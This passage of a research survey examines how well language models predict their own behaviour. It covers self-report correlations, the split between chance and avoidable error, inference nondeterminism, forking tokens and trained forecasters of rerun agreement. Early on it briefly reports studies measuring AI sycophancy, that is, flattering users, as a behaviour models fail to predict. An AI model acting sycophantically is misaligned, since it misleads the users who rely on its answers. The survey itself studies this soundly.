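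Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether it matters that the question and the behaviour come from the same conversation. They asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how cautiously the model meant to play a card game, and then gave them the task. They did this under 54 combinations of settings and prompts to see whether a model that stated a stronger intention also acted on it more. Within one conversation, the average correlation was +0.40 on three tasks, close to the typical figure for people. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour.

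In separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from +0.47 to −0.07, and only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation over all tasks. Sycophantic behaviour under a given setting in one type of session was also unrelated to behaviour under that setting in the other (−0.02), so self-reports had no stable pattern to predict. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, by contrast, other models' behaviour predicts well how sycophancy differs from subject to subject, but models still fail to predict it.

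For honesty, the correlation between self-report and behaviour fell less, from +0.67 to +0.53. The task measured how a model states and revises its confidence in an answer, and behaviour correlated at +0.45 across the two types of session. If that figure is treated as a reliability, the noise ceiling is about 0.67, and the models' self-reports reached nearly 80% of it. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to training shaping both what a model says about its confidence and how it acts on that confidence. If so, the self-report would be a useful forecast even if the model had observed nothing about itself.

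## How much of the error chance can explain

Fine-tuned models predicted properties of their own answers correctly about half the time, and GPT-5.2 foresaw whether it would refuse about nine times out of ten. Neither figure shows how good the self-prediction was, because some of the misses may have been bad luck. If researchers know the ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach, they can divide the error in two:

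1 − accuracy = (1 − ceiling) + (ceiling − accuracy)

The model's error is the sum of chance error (1 − ceiling), which no predictor could avoid, and avoidable error (ceiling − accuracy). For example, if the ceiling is 70% and accuracy is 49%, the model is wrong 51% of the time, with 30 points of chance error and 21 points of avoidable error. If the ceiling were 100%, all 51 points would be avoidable.

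Avoidable error comes mainly from the model's lack of self-knowledge, but also from replies in the wrong format and from cases where the model guesses the right word but extracts the wrong letter from it.

Researchers can't measure the ceiling, max p_i, directly, but they can measure the rerun agreement, A = Σp_i². The ceiling is at least A, and it is at most √A because its square is one of the terms in A. A rerun agreement of 58% therefore puts the ceiling between 58% and 76%. If only two answers are possible, the ceiling is exactly ½(1 + √(2A − 1)), which is 70% here.

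### Where the published figures allow a split

Binder and colleagues, Naphade and colleagues and Gondil don't report how often a model repeats its answer, so their results can't show exactly how much of the error comes from chance. Repeat rates from similar models can give rough limits.

Binder and colleagues collected the target answers at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini still gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at that setting, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. If GPT-4o gave something other than its usual answer a quarter of the time, its highest possible accuracy would be 75%. Of its 50.6-point error, 25 points would then be due to chance and about 26 would be avoidable. This overstates the role of chance, because the drift figures count any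 difference between two texts, while Binder and colleagues scored a single letter, word or choice.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Total error | Chance error, roughly | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, property of its answer (Binder) | 49.4% | 50.6 points | Up to 25 points | Drift in GPT-4o mini |
| Llama 70B, property of its answer (Binder) | 48.5% | 51.5 points | Up to 10 points | Drift in Llama 3.1 8B |
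| GPT-5.2, refusals (Gondil) | 88.9% | 11.1 points | 1 to 10 points | Larsen's reruns of Llama 3.1 8B |

The range for refusals is wide because Gondil doesn't give the temperature.

Song, Mahowald and Hu don't need to separate chance from other error, because they compared probabilities without sampling any answers. Blandfort and Pawar measured their noise ceiling, the highest correlation that sampling noise allows. Self-predictions made from the exact questions reached a median of 0.27 of that ceiling, so they captured about 7% (0.27 squared) of the real variance between situations.

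### Noise in the label and in the prediction

Claude Opus 4.7 forecast a 0.92 chance that its code would call certain functions, and the code called them in one of five runs. If the true rate were 0.92, the code would call them in at most one of five runs about 2 times in 10,000 (0.08⁵ + 5 × 0.92 × 0.08⁴). If the true rate were 0.5, that would happen 19 times in 100. Five runs are therefore enough to reject the forecast but not to estimate the true rate precisely, since its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 72%.

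Zeng and colleagues chose this case because it was a failure, so a result this bad is more likely to arise by chance than if they had picked the case in advance. If 500 forecasts of 0.92 were all correct, at least one would still look this bad about 9% of the time.

Their scoring rule for probabilities allows an exact split. Suppose the model forecasts r, the true rate is p, and the researchers estimate it from k runs. The squared error is then, on average:

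(r − p)² + p(1 − p)/k

Chance adds an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the probability that a feature appears and k is the number of runs. This is at most 0.05 with five runs and 0.25 with one. Opus's squared error was 0.52, about ten times the most that chance could cause on average with five runs. Zeng and colleagues compared 18 models using a single run per prompt, so a perfect forecast for a feature that appears half the time would score only 0.75. Their skill measure largely corrects for this because it subtracts the score of a dummy predictor, which loses the same amount to chance.

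The noise doesn't average out on yes-or-no tasks. If chance reverses a third of the labels, regardless of what they should be, measured skill is a third of true skill. More runs help if the model has a clear preference. If it gives one answer 60% of the time, a majority vote identifies that answer 68% of the time with five runs, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. But if it gives the answer only 52% of the time, a majority vote of 101 runs identifies it just 66% of the time.

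The model may also sample its prediction at random, which lowered the perfect self-predictor's accuracy by 12 points in the animal example. The split would count those points as avoidable error, wrongly suggesting that the model lacked self-knowledge. The loss can't exceed 25 points, because Σp_i² is at least the square of max p_i, and a number minus its square is at most 0.25. With two possible answers, the loss can't exceed 12.5 points.

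### Near-even choices

Using temperature 0 for the actual answer is less helpful than it seems when a model is nearly undecided. Suppose a model gives option A 52% and option B 48%, which means A's raw score is 0.08 higher. If a slight rewording of the prompt lowers A's score by 0.1 relative to B's, A drops to 49.5% and B becomes the top answer.

Suppose a model chooses A 49.5% of the time and B 50.5% of the time at temperature 1. Predicting "A" instead of "B" then hardly matters, because it is right 49.5% of the time and the best possible predictor is right only 50.5% of the time. At temperature 0 the model always chooses B, so a predictor that says "A" is always wrong, and all of its error counts as avoidable. To do better, the model would have to estimate its own scores to within a few hundredths from a hypothetical question, which rewords the prompt and may shift the scores.

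Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, give an idea of how common such choices are. They recorded the gap between the top two scores at 32,640 positions in Wikipedia text where Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had to choose the next token. The gap was under 0.25 at about 17% of these positions, which means the two leading tokens were closer than 56 to 44. A self-predictor that could only guess between the two on that share of prompts would lose about 9 points, much less than the 51 points that Binder and colleagues' models lost.

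Rewording the hypothetical question seems to matter less on average. Zeng and colleagues tried four versions of their questions on six strong models, and the average raw score over five tasks stayed between 0.79 and 0.81. Many individual predictions could still have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

### Why answers at temperature 0 still vary

At temperature 0 the decoder makes no random draw, but an answer can still change between runs because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps a limited number of digits gets 0 from (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ and 0.1 from 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). So the order of the additions affects the last digits of a model's scores.

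A user who sends the same prompt twice may get slightly different scores, which can change the outcome of a near tie. In September 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines traced this variation to the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different sizes. He also showed that a common explanation, that the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main reason. When he repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

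In He's 1,000 runs of the prompt about Richard Feynman, the answers first differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". After He rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In his speed test, the change increased a server's time on one job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version of the fix with an average slowdown of about 34%.

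Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and the top token changed at 62 of the 32,640 points, or 0.19%. At all 62 points, the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other, a split closer than about 51 to 49. Nothing changed when they ran the text alone a second time.

At that rate, if the changes are independent, about 0.2% of one-token answers would differ, compared with about 17% of 100-token answers and about 53% of 400-token answers. Short answers, such as those in Binder and colleagues' experiment, should therefore vary much less than whole paragraphs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise concludes that numerical variation affects models less when their answers are short or their probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

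The rate also depends on the setup. On one chip, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changes with a coarse number format, 45 with a finer one and none with the finest. With the coarse format, the batch changed the scores at about half the points when the text was 256 tokens long, but at none when it was 512. The same model may therefore give identical results when a researcher reruns prompts on a private machine, but vary on a busy commercial service.

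Fixing the seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random sequence, controls the sampling but not the numerical variation, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. LMSYS's software handles both, so even answers sampled at temperature 1 are repeatable. Repeatability doesn't raise the maximum accuracy of self-prediction, because the model has no access to the numbers the seed will produce. Researchers who reran every prompt with the same seed would measure 100% agreement and wrongly conclude that chance explained none of the error.

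### One early word in a long answer

A model that reasons in writing before it answers samples hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a single one can determine its final answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such tokens in answers by GPT-3.5. They first generated one answer to each question. At every token, they substituted each alternative that had at least a 5% chance, up to ten, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They used these to estimate the probability of each final answer at every point in the text, and used a statistical test to find sudden jumps. The method used about a million tokens per question, so they covered only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

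In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on it would almost certainly answer Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. If it had written "Robin" there, its answers would have been quite different. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

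The temperature-0 answer was the text that led to Mia Sara. A model that correctly predicted its most probable final answer would have answered Robin Tunney and been marked wrong. This is a real case of the problem in the earlier "black bear" and "cat" example, where always taking the most probable next token doesn't lead to the most probable answer.

Some forks are less meaningful. In a physics question, the outcome depended on the first digit the model wrote for its result, which was 9 with 54% probability and 8 with 29%. In a maths problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add an unnecessary detail.

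| Task | Questions with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Factual questions that need several steps | 32% |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% |
| School maths problems | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

Forks limit how accurately anyone can predict the answer before the reasoning starts. They matter less to someone who reads the reasoning as it is written, because the answer is nearly certain after the fork. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and 30 questions per task is a small sample. The classifiers that Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained in 2026 could usually predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before any reasoning, which suggests that on many questions the answer doesn't depend on a later random draw.

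### Forecasting how often a model repeats itself

Measuring rerun agreement takes many runs, and each one takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to estimate rerun agreement from a single run. Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model that reasons before answering. They gave it 4,500 questions, split equally among factual claims to check against evidence, logic puzzles, and maths word problems that sometimes have no answer. They ran each question ten times at temperature 0.6.

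Each run's label is the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. If seven of ten runs say "true" and three say "false", the label is 6/9 for each "true" run and 2/9 for each "false" one. The average of the ten labels, 53%, is an unbiased estimate of the rerun agreement. Adding the squares of the observed shares would give 58%, which is too high because it counts each run as agreeing with itself.

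Levy and colleagues built the forecaster by adding a component that outputs one number to a copy of OLMo. They then trained the whole network to predict the label from a question, the reasoning and the answer. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts rank the runs correctly by agreement and about 0 if the order is random. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same task on the same runs without special training.

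| Questions | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.580 | 0.537 | 0.607 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.627 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| Maths word problems | 0.140 | 0.058 | −0.043 |
| All together | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |

The forecaster's overall lead is large and statistically clear, but most of it comes from the logic puzzles. Opus did slightly better on factual claims, and none of the three did well on the maths problems. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computing power. With a second target, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740, GPT-5.4 0.224 and Opus 0.267.

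A version of the forecaster that saw only the question scored 0.348, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with the whole run. Seeing the reasoning raised the forecaster's score to 0.568. Each label rests on at most nine other runs, so a true agreement of 70% would produce labels with a standard deviation of at least 15 points. Because of this noise, the forecaster may be closer to the best possible score than 0.571 suggests, but Levy and colleagues don't compute a noise ceiling.

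They also asked OLMo how likely it was to repeat its answer. Its forecasts scored −0.025 when it was shown one of its own runs in a new prompt, and 0.159 when it was asked as a follow-up in the same conversation. GPT-5.4, an outsider, did better than either. Because GPT-5.4 is far more capable, OLMo may still have some inside information, but if so, it couldn't report it usefully when asked.

The trained forecaster did better starting from OLMo's own weights than when the same network started from random weights, which scored only 0.477. That doesn't show privileged access either, because Levy and colleagues didn't try starting from a different trained model, which might have done as well.

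### Choices that only sound random

A model's choices can be highly predictable even when it is asked to choose at random. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked models of that period to flip a coin. The ceiling on prediction accuracy for a fair coin is 50%, but Llama 3 answered "heads" in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. Its average chance of answering "tails" was therefore very likely no more than 0.5%, which puts the ceiling at 99.5% or higher.

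Suppose a model almost always says "heads" when asked to flip a coin, but it predicts its flips from what it knows about real coins and guesses "heads" only half the time. Its predictions would be right about half the time. Nearly all of that 50-point error would be avoidable, even though the result would look like pure luck. Always predicting "heads" would be right nearly every time and would take no self-knowledge. Accurate predictions of coin flips therefore can't show that a model has self-knowledge, although inaccurate ones can show that it lacks it.

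Llama 3's longer sequences were also predictable. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked it for 20 flips, 97% of its sequences began with heads, tails, heads, heads, compared with one in 16 for a fair coin. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict each flip from the seven before it. Its mean squared error is 0.25 for a fair coin and just over 0.24 for sequences that people make up. The error was 0.149 for Llama 3 but 0.248 for its successor, Llama 3.1, which was nearly as unpredictable as a coin.

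Higher temperatures reduced these patterns but did not remove them. Newer models can be just as one-sided, as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 were in Foster's 2026 experiment when they could reason before choosing.

### What an experiment would have to report

To separate chance from missing self-knowledge, an experiment needs the rerun agreement, the self-prediction score and the cross-prediction score on the same prompts.

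Measuring rerun agreement takes little compute, because two runs per prompt are enough to estimate the average over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. The runs need different seeds and should be spread over time on the service under test, so that they include any variation from batches. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that answers to multiple-choice questions are trivial to compare because each is a single letter. For free text, researchers have to compare the property that the model predicts, not the whole text.

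When there are few runs, the share of the most common answer overestimates the ceiling on prediction accuracy. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one will make up 62% of ten runs on average, because the runs usually don't split evenly. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the runs to find the most common answer and the other half to measure how often it occurs.

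Both predictors should answer the hypothetical question at temperature 0. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that the ceiling is 70%, the model predicts itself with 49% accuracy, and the best outside predictor scores 45%. Chance accounts for 30 points of the model's error, the other 21 are avoidable, and the model beats the outside predictor by 4 points. Without the ceiling, a reader couldn't tell whether that advantage is small because the outside predictor is good or because no predictor could do much better.

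Binder and colleagues report self-prediction and cross-prediction scores but not rerun agreement. Levy and colleagues report rerun agreement and use outside predictors, but those predictors were given a finished run before forecasting. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues came closest to combining these measurements in 2026, with 30 runs per prompt and models trained on each other's behaviour. However, they discarded edits with a moderate effect, so their result gives little evidence about prompts on which a model is nearly undecided.
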